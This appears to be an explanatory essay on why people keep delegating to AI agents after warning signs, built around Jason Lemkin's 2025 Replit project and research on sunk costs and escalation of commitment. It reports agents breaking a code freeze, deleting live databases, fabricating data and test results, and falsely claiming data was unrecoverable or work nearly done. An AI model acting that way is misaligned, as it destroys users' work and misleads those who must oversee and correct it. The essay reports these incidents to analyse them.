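# Why users keep delegating to AI agents after clear warning signs

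## What delegating to an agent means, and one user who carried on after a disaster

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending an email that a chatbot would only draft. People use agents to write software, tidy folders and order groceries. Some of that work goes visibly wrong, as when the agent deletes data, ignores an instruction or reports a result it never obtained, yet users often keep delegating to it. Well before agents existed, researchers were asking why people persist with failing projects or keep relying on machines that make mistakes, and when they would do better to stop.

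Delegation means giving an agent a task together with the access and freedom to carry it out. The access and freedom may matter more than the task. For example, two people can ask the same agent to fix the same fault in a program, but one lets it work only on a copy and reads each command before it runs, while the other gives it the passwords to the live system and leaves it unsupervised. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, coded 695 publicly reported incidents and argue that how much of a failure the user can notice, halt or reverse depends on this arrangement as well as on the underlying model. All twelve of their types of failure occurred both when the user took part in every step and when the agent ran by itself. Because they studied only failures that became public, their data cannot show how often agents fail.

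A warning sign is an event the user could observe that should raise their estimate of the agent's chance of failing or doing harm. An event can be a warning sign even if the user didn't notice it or it doesn't justify stopping. A minor sign may warrant raising the estimate slightly without any change in behaviour.

Withdrawal means taking back some or all of a delegation. A user can stop one task and delegate the next on the same terms. They can go back to requiring the agent to ask permission before it acts, or remove its access to a database or a payment card while letting it do everything else. More drastically, they can switch to a competitor's agent or stop using agents altogether. Whether someone still pays for a subscription is therefore a poor measure of withdrawal, because a user can keep paying after taking back nearly all the access that mattered, or cancel and give the same access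 to a rival product.

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a course of action, such as money or time, after evidence that it is failing. With an agent, it can also mean giving the agent wider access. Escalation in this sense may or may not be a mistake.

### Jason Lemkin and Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin is an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community and events business for founders of subscription software companies. He is not a developer, but in July 2025 he tried to build a commercial product with Replit's coding agent, without writing code or hiring anyone who could. In this approach, which users call "vibe coding", they describe in ordinary language what a program should do, and the agent writes it. Lemkin gave himself 30 days and posted about the project as he went. The fullest day-by-day account is The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production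 database, faked data, told fibs galore* (2025).

Lemkin's first long post, *Vibe Coding Is the Future*, appeared on SaaStr on July 12. In it, he called putting an app online a "Pure dopamine hit". He had spent $200 in two and a half days and judged the product 5 to 10 percent complete, which implies a final bill of $2,000 to $4,000. He also recognized the limits and recommended buying established software for anything that had to work flawlessly.

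According to Gil in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, the trouble began on day 4, which was July 13 by the dates in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The agent began overwriting the app without being asked. It also produced false reports, filled the database with invented people and built a sham algorithm that made the system look as if it worked.

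On day 7 Lemkin published his most enthusiastic post, *How I learned to stop worrying and love the vibe coding bill*, on SaaStr. Three and a half days into the project, he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan, and had spent more than $200 the day before. He had set no budget or usage alerts, though he advised readers to set both. He itemised a forecast of $5,415 for the whole project but expected to spend nearer $8,000. "I'm not even mad about it," he wrote. "I'm locked in." He gave himself even odds of finishing, and compared the bill with the $50,000 to $150,000 he thought a development team would cost. According to Gil, the agent's output that day described its work as "lazy and deceptive".

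The next day, July 17, Lemkin complained that the agent "was lying and being deceptive all day". It had covered up faults with fake data and misreported the result of a unit test, an automatic check on one piece of the code. By then he had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody, including the agent, may change anything. On July 18 he announced that Replit "goes rogue during a code freeze and shutdown and deletes our entire database".

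SaaStr's own review of the incident lists 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles in the deleted database, and eleven warnings in capital letters that the agent should make no changes. According to the review, the deletion happened because the development and live versions of the app shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised, and the agent had direct access to it. Asked to explain itself, the agent generated text saying it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. A language model's account of its own motives is weak evidence, and the agent's access to the live database explains more of what happened.

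The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not recover the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. On July 19 he reported that the rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit explained in its introductory documentation that rollback covered database changes. The outlet also doubted whether "production" was the right word for such a hastily built project, and noted that Lemkin had not published his full sequence of prompts. Most of the story rests on his posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion.

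After discovering the loss, Lemkin posted, "I will never trust @Replit again" (Landymore, *AI-Powered Coding Assistant Deletes Company Database, Says Restoring It Is Impossible*). He was using the product again on July 19. On July 20 he tried another code freeze, posted that there was "no way to enforce" one, and watched the agent break it seconds later. According to The Register, he kept going that day until he found that Replit could not guarantee that it would run a unit test without deleting a database.

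Masad replied publicly on July 20. He said the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible" and announced that Replit was automatically separating development databases from live ones. He also said that a mode was coming that would let users plan with the agent without letting it touch the code, and he promised a refund and an investigation. Lemkin answered the same day, "Mega improvements - love it!" SaaStr was less enthusiastic in its review, noting that the planning mode would still not enforce a code freeze.

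Two days later, on July 22, Lemkin posted his reasons for staying, which SFist reproduces. "I am not loyal to the company and not even a fan," he wrote, but the app had three core advantages "for now". He listed "I Know It" first, and added that he had tried another leading product the day before. Athrappully (2025), in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, summarises his case as familiarity plus a belief that the competitors would not be much better. The same day, Lemkin warned others that agents "cannot be trusted, and that is by design".

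He kept using Replit, but he gave it less access, checked its work more, and narrowed the kind of work he handed over. In SaaStr's *We've Now Shipped 3 Vibe Coded Apps to Production*, he reports that the original app had still not launched after more than 100 hours of work. The three that did launch were far simpler, and for one of them he worked out the difficult calculations elsewhere and gave Replit the results to display. He left SaaStr's ten years of articles on its old website, out of the agent's reach, because "I can't trust the AI Agent with it." In SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*, he recommends, among other habits, testing every feature personally and rolling back at least once a day during active development.

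By late 2025 Lemkin's tone had changed again. SaaStr's *The Day AI Agents Stopped Being Tools and Became My Team* (2025) claims more than ten production apps in 125 days, used over 750,000 times in total, and describes Replit's agent as "part of my team". These are Lemkin's own figures, from a talk he gave at Replit. SaaStr (2026) puts the total at more than twelve apps and says that the company's marketing and customer success functions run on Replit. The same page advertises classes that SaaStr and Replit were jointly holding at SaaStr's annual conference, so by then he had a commercial reason to speak well of the product.

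Such events recur. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reported that in April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms, along with the backups stored beside it. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) describes 30 hours of chaos before the company recovered its data. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, the founder, Jer Crane, told ABC News that the episode had not changed his overall stance on AI. That is an opinion about the technology, not yet a decision about what an agent may access.

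### Four explanations that all fit

Carrying on may have been the right decision. The forward-looking rule ignores what a person has already spent and picks the option with the best expected result from now on, so an agent that has failed badly can still beat the alternatives. Lemkin's own numbers support carrying on. If the finished app was worth $50,000, the bottom of his range, an even chance of getting it was worth $25,000, against a bill of $8,000 to $10,000. But this calculation uses odds he gave before the deletion, and it leaves out his evenings and weekends and any harm to the people in the database. Such harm was a real possibility, since he later wrote that the app's login system had leaked data. Still, by July 22 he had his records back, the vendor was closing the worst gap, and he had looked at a competitor. The later apps are weaker support for his decision than they seem, because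 he could not have known in July how much the agent would improve.

Another explanation is that users continue because they have already invested a lot and want to justify it. By the time of the deletion, Lemkin had put in over 100 hours and many hundreds of dollars, and he had told a large audience that he would build this product in 30 days. "I Know It" could support this explanation or one based on future benefit. The hours spent learning a tool can't be recovered, but the skill gained makes the next app easier to build, which would matter even to someone who ignored past investment. What Lemkin did afterwards is hard to reconcile with a strong version of this explanation, because he left the project unfinished after all those hours and publicly called it a failure. Admitting this perhaps did him little harm, as his post about the deletion drew almost 2.5 million views.

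Lemkin may also have seen the warnings and gone on checking and trusting the agent about as much as before. False reports and invented people had appeared before his day 7 post, which was mostly about money and excitement. After a full day of catching the agent in fabrications, he accepted its statement that the data could not be recovered. He told Fortune that with what he knew now, he would have challenged it. But he did notice the fabrications, and he posted about them and repeated his instructions eleven times, though he did not change what the agent could access.

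That may be because he had few means of doing so, which fits the remaining explanation, that employers and vendors make stopping hard. Nobody employed Lemkin, so his case bears only on the vendor. In July 2025 Replit gave its agent direct access to the only database and offered neither a planning mode nor an enforced freeze. A user who wanted to delegate somewhat less could only type instructions in capitals or leave. Wang and colleagues, who include the Replit deletion among their incidents, conclude that users need controls between full delegation and doing the work by hand. The refund and quick repairs were good customer service, but they also gave Lemkin a reason to stay.

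Each of these explanations predicts what Lemkin did in the week after the deletion, so more detail about him would not help us choose between them. News coverage also favours people like him over users who cancelled quietly after the first false report. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to vary one thing at a time. They could offer the same prospects to people who have already paid and people who have not, or show the same error to users who can cut off access with a click and users who cannot. Few researchers have run such comparisons with AI agents, so much of the evidence comes from older automation and from decisions that involve no machine.

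## The view that carrying on is often the right decision

A failure is a reason to leave an agent only if it makes the agent look worse than whatever would replace it. Contractors also miss deadlines, rival agents also delete files, and people who do the job themselves also make mistakes, so one failure often isn't enough to make the agent look worse. People easily confuse the size of a loss with the strength of the evidence. Losing a database is a large loss, but it is one event, and someone who has watched the same agent finish two hundred tasks without harm can weigh it against those.

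The forward-looking rule turns this thought into a calculation. For each option, the user multiplies the chance of success by what success is worth, then subtracts what the option will still cost: further fees, supervision time and expected harm, which is the chance of a damaging event times the loss it would cause. In symbols, the net value of an option is

pV − F − S − qL

where p is the chance of success, V the value of the finished work, F the further fees, S the user's supervision time priced in money, q the chance of a damaging event and L the resulting loss. The user picks the option with the highest net value. Doing nothing is always available and is worth zero.

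### An invented example

Suppose a shop owner has spent $600 on an agent that is building a stock-tracking program. The finished program would be worth $2,000 to the owner. Letting the agent continue would cost another $150 in fees and $500 worth of the owner's supervision. The agent has a 60% chance of finishing and a 1% chance of doing $4,000 of damage to the sales records. A contractor would charge $1,450, need no supervision and have a 95% chance of success. The deadline leaves time for only one of them to try.

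Agent: 0.60 × $2,000 − $150 − $500 − 0.01 × $4,000 = $510

Contractor: 0.95 × $2,000 − $1,450 = $450

The agent comes out $60 ahead, although it is far more likely to fail. Both lines leave out the $600 because no choice will recover it. Subtracting it from both would give −$90 and −$150, and the agent would still be $60 ahead. Even with those negative totals, stopping now would be worse, because the owner would be down the full $600.

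Before deciding, the owner gives the agent ten other jobs around the shop, and one of them ends in a harmful event. How far the 1% estimate should move depends on how much experience it was based on. Statisticians often use a Beta distribution for this, a curve that shows how plausible each possible value of q is. Its height at q is proportional to q^(a−1) × (1−q)^(b−1), and its average, a/(a+b), serves as the estimate. Roughly, a counts the harmful tasks seen so far and b the harmless ones, so a+b is the number of past tasks behind the estimate. After k harmful events in n new tasks, the estimate becomes (a+k)/(a+b+n).

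Suppose an owner estimates a 1% chance of a harmful event per task and gives that estimate the weight of 100 past tasks, so a = 1 and b = 99. One harmful event in ten tasks raises the estimate to 2/110, or about 1.8%. Expected harm rises from $40 to about $73, the agent nets about $477, and the owner should continue. A second owner gives the same 1% estimate the weight of only ten tasks, so a = 0.1 and b = 9.9. The same event raises this owner's estimate to 1.1/20, or 5.5%. Expected harm is now $220, the agent nets $330, and the owner should switch to the contractor. The two options tie at 2.5%, which the more experienced owner would reach after a second harmful event in the next ten tasks.

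Either owner could also carry on but give the agent less access. Suppose having it work on a copy of the records adds $50 in supervision costs and cuts the possible loss from $4,000 to $400.

| | Estimated chance of harm | Agent with live access | Agent working on a copy | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the harmful event | 1% | $510 | $496 | $450 |
| After it, estimate with the weight of 100 tasks | 1.8% | $477 | $493 | $450 |
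| After it, estimate with the weight of 10 tasks | 5.5% | $330 | $478 | $450 |

The copy was not quite worth the trouble before the event, but afterwards it is the best choice for both owners, including the one who would otherwise have left.

A small drop in the agent's chance of success would overturn the experienced owner's case for continuing with live access. The calculation keeps that chance at 60%, but an agent that damages records is probably also worse at the job than the owner thought. Each percentage point is worth $20, so at 58% the contractor would be the better choice.

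The Beta calculation also assumes that every task carries the same independent chance of harm. That is reasonable when a failure has no known cause, but some failures reveal a persistent fault. If an agent can reach the live records and doesn't reliably obey an order to leave them alone, it will probably do the same damage when the same situation recurs. A hundred harmless tasks that never created that situation are little evidence to the contrary. So whether one failure is weak evidence depends on what the user learns about its cause.

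### Better tools and more experienced users

Vendors keep changing their agents, so an old failure is a poorer guide to how the next task will go. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that between August and December, the success rate of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, doubled on its own staff's hardest tasks, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers research work inside that company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents there finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Someone who gave up on agents in March because they failed at such tasks would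 have been relying on a badly outdated estimate by the autumn.

These figures come from companies that build agents and employ experts to use them. They measure success, so they don't show whether harmful events became rarer. A good record is also less informative after the agent's version changes. If the experienced shop owner gave the hundred past tasks half weight because the vendor had since replaced the model, the harmful event would raise the estimate to exactly 2.5%, and the agent would lose its advantage over the contractor. Expected improvement is a reason to try the agent again in six months, but it doesn't help with work that is due today.

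Users also get better at delegating as they learn which jobs an agent does badly. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. A researcher who learns this difference from a failure can hand over the monitoring and keep the other work, which makes the agent more useful to them than it was before the failure.

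Anthropic found some sign of such learning in how people supervise Claude Code. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), while more experienced users interrupted in about 9%. The company interprets this as experienced users letting the agent run and stepping in when something needs correcting. That is plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But experienced users also approve fewer actions in advance, which leaves them more to interrupt. Part of the difference may also arise because people who quit after a bad first week are not counted among experienced users.

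Many mistakes are also easy to undo. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see everything that happened afterward. The share of whole tasks that include an irreversible step must be higher, because one task can involve hundreds of actions. Still, the low share of irreversible actions supports a modest estimate of L for ordinary work. The estimate should be much higher wherever the agent can reach something that nobody has backed up.

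Switching to another agent may also be worse than staying. The rival may share the same faults, and the user would have to learn from scratch how it behaves, which is roughly what Lemkin argued when he stayed with Replit. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues more generally that the harder it is to switch, the less often switching is worthwhile. People who drop every tool at the first disappointment also never learn what any of them can do, and the essay draws on the economist Felix Hoeffler's argument that persistence sacrifices some immediate gain for faster learning.

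Having a fallback can be a reason to carry on. If the shop owner had time to hire the contractor after a failed attempt, letting the agent try first would be worth $180 more, because the contractor could still do the job in the 40% of cases where the agent fails. Even the less experienced owner should then let the agent try first.

### When past spending is evidence

Under the rule, the $600 doesn't count as a cost, but the fact that the program is still unfinished after $600 may be informative. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that people can rationally take past spending into account in many situations, because of what it reveals, how it affects their reputation, or limits on their money and time. Their argument is about economic decisions in general and predates AI agents.

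The first reason depends on what economists call the hazard, which here is the chance that the next $100 finishes the job, given that nothing so far has. If finishing is worth $2,000 and fees are the only cost, the next $100 is worth spending whenever that chance exceeds 5%. In a 2007 working version, which *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes at length, McAfee and colleagues point out that past spending is irrelevant only if the hazard is exactly constant. A user who has spent a lot has more reason to go on if the hazard rises as work proceeds, because they are probably close to the end, but has reason to stop if it falls.

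McAfee and colleagues think that greater investment usually means success is closer, but with agents it is easy to imagine the opposite too. An agent that has built eight of the ten screens in an app is probably closer to finishing, while one making its sixth attempt at the same fault probably can't fix it. This information affects the shop owner's 60% chance of success. It makes sense for the owner to raise that figure because the screens are nearly done, but not to leave it unchanged and add a bonus for not wasting $600.

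In *Mnemonomics*, Baliga and Ely (2011) cite a study of geologists who had to decide whether to continue an oil exploration project after one to four dry wells. The more money had gone into dry wells, the less willing the geologists were to continue. Baliga and Ely suggest that people sometimes do the opposite because someone who has forgotten the details of their original forecast can infer from a large outlay that they must once have expected a large return. In their own experiment, higher sunk costs made participants more inclined to continue when memory was limited, reversing the usual tendency. An agent's user who has kept the original forecast doesn't need this inference and can check whether the forecast still holds.

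Limits on money and time work differently, because they remove options. If the shop owner started with a budget of $1,500, the $600 already spent leaves $900, which is not enough to pay the contractor, so the choice is between the agent and no program. A short deadline similarly makes switching to another agent less worthwhile, because the user has fewer weeks to make up for the effort of learning it.

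Reputation is the most awkward of the three reasons. The philosopher Doody argues that it can be reasonable to continue because of what one has already put in, since people have good reason to want a life story that makes them look like desirable teammates. A consultant who promised a client an agent-built product might lose future work by abandoning it, and that future cost should count in the decision. But this reason applies only to how other people see the user, since the user owes the agent no loyalty. It is also hard for an observer to tell whether someone is continuing for this reason or to defend an earlier decision.

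A newer argument applies when the choice is close. According to IESE Insight, the decision researcher Johannes Müller-Trede and co-authors suggest that people sometimes have incomplete preferences, meaning they cannot say which of two options they prefer. Having picked one, they may stick with it to stay consistent. This could explain why a user stays with one of two agents that have different strengths, but it is a weak reason to stay with an agent that has just failed badly.

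### How daily users weigh errors

Some of this reasoning appears in interviews. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people who used chatbots every day (18 in the United States, 19 in Singapore and 14 in Germany). "Agency" here means a person's ability to take meaningful action in the world and is unrelated to AI agents. Between April and July 2025, each participant recorded short videos about three notable experiences with AI, then sat for an interview of about two hours at home or at work. Four participants in each country spent another hour with the researchers and a friend or relative, which let the researchers compare accounts. The researchers later interviewed 12 participants again.

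One participant, whom the researchers call Rhonda, ran a small business and asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done. It failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. Yet she said "it wasn't like I'm not going to use it anymore." She credited the chatbot with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult, and felt that it had taken her from 60 percent of her potential to over 80.

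Among participants who felt that AI had made them more capable, even errors with serious consequences did not significantly change usage. Beacock and colleagues conclude that these users were weighing gains against the harm from errors more than deciding whether to trust the AI. Teddy, a salesman, came close to stating the forward-looking rule when he said that using the tool was "worth the risk" if a wrong answer was unlikely and would do little damage. Sal, a medical student, laughed off an invented figure he had received in reply to a question about investing, saying that the chatbot "isn't supposed to be reliable".

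This is good evidence that people describe their persistence as a trade-off, but it doesn't show whether the trade-off was a good one. Rhonda's largest gains came from personal advice, and they are weak evidence of whether a chatbot can deliver a presentation by tomorrow morning. If she applied the rule to each task separately, she might keep asking the chatbot for advice but never again leave it a job with a deadline. Her remark is consistent with her doing that.

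Other participants fit the view less well. Lila kept revising work emails with ChatGPT long after it had stopped being useful, then blamed herself for the wasted time. She said she tended to believe that anything it produced was much better than her own work. Teddy switched to DeepSeek when ChatGPT got stuck and got his answer immediately. Beacock and colleagues link this difference to people's confidence in their own judgement.

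The study also has limits as evidence about agents. When the researchers collected their data, agents were not yet widespread, and participants mainly used chatbots. A person can usually catch a chatbot's mistake before acting on it, but an agent may already have acted. The recruiters looked for daily users, so anyone who had quit after a bad error could not take part. The study also relies on the gains people felt, and Beacock and colleagues allow that some may be illusory. This is a serious possibility because people can badly misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Google, which sells a chatbot, funded the research and employs several of the researchers.

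### What would refute this view

An observer with enough freedom to choose the estimates of a user's prospects can make almost any decision to keep delegating look sensible afterwards. The view that carrying on is often right therefore has to make predictions that could turn out false. One is that two users with the same prospects should make the same choice, however much time or money each has already spent.

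Guenzel's *In Too Deep* tested a prediction of this kind on companies. In some mergers, the buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rises after the parties sign a binding agreement, the purchase costs more, for reasons unrelated to the business being bought. A buyer that followed the forward-looking rule would ignore the difference, but Guenzel found that moving from a cost change at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th reduced the rate at which buyers later sold off the acquired business by 8 to 9 percent. Sunk cost by itself therefore seems to affect who persists in corporate acquisitions.

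Researchers could run a similar test with agents. They could show every participant the same failure, refund the fees of a randomly chosen half, then offer everyone the same choice between continuing and switching. The refunds would have to be small compared with participants' budgets and come from the researchers, since a refund from the vendor might raise people's opinion of the vendor. Everyone would also need a written description of the prospects, so that nobody who had forgotten the forecast had to infer it from what they had paid. If people without a refund still continued more often than those with one, the forward-looking rule could not explain the difference.

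The view would also fail for users who continue when their own estimates favour leaving. To find them, researchers could ask people to estimate the chance of success, the chance and cost of harm, and the value of the best alternative before they choose, because people may later adjust their estimates to fit what they did. A shop owner who put the chance of harm at 5.5% and still left the agent with live access would be choosing an option worth $120 less, by their own figures, than hiring the contractor. This test checks only whether choices follow from beliefs, so a user who sincerely puts the chance of harm at 1% when it is really 10% would pass it while making a bad decision.

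## The view that past investment and self-justification keep users in

If two users face the same prospects with an agent and the one who has spent more is more likely to stay, expected future results alone don't explain the difference. Psychologists and management researchers have proposed several explanations since the 1970s. People may want to defend an earlier decision, hate to waste what they have paid for, gamble to avoid accepting a loss, or want to finish a job that is almost done. The classic experiments concern company divisions, aircraft and theatre seats. They predate AI agents by decades, so applying their findings to agents is an inference.

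### Defending an earlier decision

In 1976 the organisational psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 students at the University of Illinois to play the finance officer of a struggling company. Some of them decided which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would receive $10 million. Others read that another officer had already made the choice. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the funded division had recovered and the other had declined, or the reverse. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two. Staw measured commitment by how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first $10 million.

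Students who had made the first choice and seen it fail gave that division the most, a little over $13 million on average, compared with $8 million to $10 million in the other groups. Staw concluded that they were justifying themselves, because moving the money would have meant admitting a mistake and a bigger investment might still prove them right.

By analogy, someone who chose an agent and talked colleagues into using it should be slower to leave after a failure than someone who inherited the same agent from a predecessor. But attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have had mixed results. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, ran it again with 400 people online, using nearly the same materials. These are the average amounts that participants gave to the division funded first:

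| | That division had done well | That division had done badly |
|---|---|---|
| Participant made the first choice | $11.5 million | $8.4 million |
| Another officer made it | $9.0 million | $7.0 million |

People gave more to a division they had picked themselves. If they did so to defend a mistake, personal choice should have mattered most after a failure, but it added only $1.4 million after a failure and $2.5 million after a success. That difference could easily be chance. People whose own choice had failed also gave it less than half of the new money, so on average they were already backing away from it.

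A simpler explanation is that people who pick a division think it is the better one, and bad results only partly change their minds. Someone who picked an agent after comparing several may likewise keep using it because they still rate it highly, not because they need to justify their choice. Staw's design can't distinguish this explanation from self-justification, since the people who made no choice may never have favoured that division.

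Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, writing in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), found even less. Their 365 Polish-speaking participants gave more to whichever division was doing well, no matter who had chosen it. Dhanda and colleagues suggest that the translation may explain this result. Another possible reason is that Białek and colleagues dropped a step in which Staw's students wrote down why they had made their first choice. If writing out reasons commits people to a choice, the closest equivalent for an agent's user would be writing a memo that recommends the agent to the rest of the company.

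Singer and Singer (1986) had already repeated the condition in which people see their own choice fail, and found no escalation. Some participants cut the division's funds and others split the money about evenly. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to repeat Staw's experiment, lists another by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt in 2022, with mixed results. Together, these results modestly support the idea that people favour their own choices, but give little support to the idea that failure makes people more committed to them.

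### Paying for something, and nearly finishing it

Sunk costs might keep people committed even when they have no decision to defend. In a 1985 study by the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer, some buyers of $15 theatre season tickets received a discount of $2 or $7 at random. Over the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used about 4.1 tickets each, while those with either discount used about 3.3. The difference faded in the second half.

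As with a season ticket, someone who paid full price for a monthly agent plan might keep giving the agent work to get their money's worth, even after it has botched a task. Credits already used are a sunk cost, but unspent credits that the vendor won't refund are a good reason to prefer that agent for the next small job, since using them costs nothing more.

Arkes and Blumer also asked people to imagine running an aviation company that was developing a plane invisible to radar. The project had a budget of $10 million and was 90% complete when a competitor started selling a faster, cheaper plane that radar also could not detect. Of 48 people, 41 would have spent the remaining $1 million. Another 60 people read that the company had not yet spent anything on such a plane and that an employee suggested using its last $1 million of research funds to develop one. Only ten agreed, although the project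 would cost the same from that point and the rival plane was just as good.

This comparison mixes two factors, because the plane in the first version was both expensive and almost finished. In 1993 the management researchers Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied the two separately, so that a project could be nearly done after little spending or barely begun after a lot. People were more willing to continue when more of the project was complete, and the amount spent made little difference. Much of what looked like reluctance to waste money may therefore have been a wish to finish the project.

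Wanting to finish a project is often sensible, because a nearly finished one usually needs less money and time for the same reward. But the user can often give half-finished code to a contractor or another agent, so being close to the end is a reason to finish the app but not necessarily to keep using the agent that just deleted something. Lemkin instead abandoned his original app and kept the agent. In the older experiments, people could leave only by abandoning the project, so the results may overstate how strongly past investment keeps people using a tool.

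The agent may also be the source of the progress estimate. A board can send an engineer to look at a half-built plane, but a user who can't read code may have only the agent's report that nine of the ten screens work. Rhonda kept waiting for her investor presentation because of such reports. If people respond to completion as strongly as Conlon and Garland found, false progress reports could do more to keep them going than money already spent. Researchers could test this by showing users the same unfinished work with different completion figures.

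### Gambling to avoid a loss

Glen Whyte, a management scholar, argued in 1986 that prospect theory could explain escalation without self-justification. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the theory, proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and often take risks to avoid a sure loss. When they asked people to choose between a sure loss of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, 92% preferred the gamble, although it loses 3,200 on average.

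A user of an AI agent can face the same choice. Suppose someone has spent $600 on an app that would be worth $800 when finished, and spending another $200 would give the agent a 20% chance of finishing it. Counting from today, stopping loses nothing and continuing loses $40 on average (0.20 × $800 − $200 = −$40), so the user should stop. But if the user counts from the start of the project, stopping means a certain loss of $600, while continuing means an 80% chance of losing $800 and a 20% chance of breaking even. These are Kahneman and Tversky's odds, with their amounts divided by five, and most people would probably take the gamble.

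Whyte's explanation requires only that users keep a running total and hate to close it at a loss, so it also applies to users who didn't choose the agent. Two users with identical prospects could then act differently because one thinks of the $600 as last month's expense and the other as money still to win back. The explanation can't fully account for the results of Staw's task, since Dhanda and colleagues found that people gave more to divisions they had picked themselves even when both groups saw the same accounts.

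Losses can also lead people to stop investing. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022) gave participants a project with real money at stake, then let them choose whether to invest more. The larger the first investment, the less likely they were to continue. Negrini and colleagues think that aversion to risk or to losses can explain this if people consider the project in isolation. Someone who does so and adds $200 to a $600 investment risks losing $800 in total, which may feel much worse than risking $200 alone. So we can't predict from dislike of losses alone whether a user with a large bill will keep using an agent.

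### What happens when people bear the cost

Reviews of the research seem to support the view that past investment keeps people in. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) combined more than 160 studies of escalation and found more of it when people had already spent more money or time, had made the first decision themselves, or were close to finishing. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2015), in another meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), divided the evidence into two kinds of decision. In a utilisation decision, a person has paid for one of several available things and chooses which to use, like a subscriber deciding whether to open a rival's better agent. In a progress decision, the person must invest more to get any result, like a user buying more credits to finish an app.

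But most of the experiments behind such reviews used imaginary money. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* reports that almost no tests of self-justification have had real consequences for participants. Negrini and colleagues found the usual sunk cost effect when they asked about hypothetical scenarios, but their participants did the opposite with real money. Pooling a hundred hypothetical studies makes the average more precise but doesn't show what people do with real money.

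In the University of Warwick working paper *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025) tried to remove several faults of the earlier experiments. One is that a discount may change what people think of the product. A theatregoer who pays $8 for a $15 ticket may suspect the plays are poor. Another is that a discount feels like a gain, whereas the theory concerns people who feel they have made a loss.

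In their online experiment, 1,806 people earned some money and then bought a ticket to a second task, which paid them for counting zeros. The price was randomly set at $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50, and participants knew this beforehand, so the price gave no indication of the task's quality. They could stop whenever they liked. Participants continued for nearly 14 minutes on average, and those who had paid $2.50 continued 1.1 minutes longer than those who had paid $0.50, a very small effect (0.09 standard deviations). The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if price had no effect, was 0.053 on a one-sided test planned in advance. An ordinary two-sided test would roughly double it.

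The researchers also predicted where the effect should appear. If people have an earnings target, and a dollar matters more to them below it than above it, then raising the price should affect how long they play only if it pushes them below the target. In this design, play times should have been the same at the two lower prices and jumped at the highest. Instead, they rose by about half a minute at each step. With an effect this small, the data can't rule out the predicted pattern, but they don't support it either.

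The second experiment took place on YouTube, where viewers can normally skip certain adverts after five seconds. A browser extension randomly changed the wait to zero or ten seconds for some of the 11,328 videos that 410 people opened over four weeks. Viewers with the ten-second wait spent 6.8 seconds longer on adverts than those with no wait, but did not watch the videos for longer overall. They were also 5.2 percentage points more likely to leave before the video started. A few seconds of waiting is tiny compared with a month of work with an agent, so the null result on viewing time is weak evidence about large investments. The early departures may be more instructive, because they show that demanding more of people at the start can drive them away before they have a reason to stay.

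Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues review earlier field experiments, which mostly found no sunk-cost effect. People who paid more did not use water treatment or mosquito nets more, or attend more tutorials. In Ecuador, however, attendance was higher in schools where pupils had to pay for their uniforms. Guenzel's evidence for the effect in mergers is also hard to dismiss. Perhaps sunk costs matter more when they reach millions and a chief executive has to explain them.

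People may be more reluctant to give up something they worked for than something they paid for. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had participants earn a lottery by working, then offered to swap it for one that was better in every respect. Twenty-three percent kept the worse lottery. The endowment effect, the tendency to value something more once you own it, explained only about a third of this. A comparable user would stay with an agent even when offered a plainly better one at the same price.

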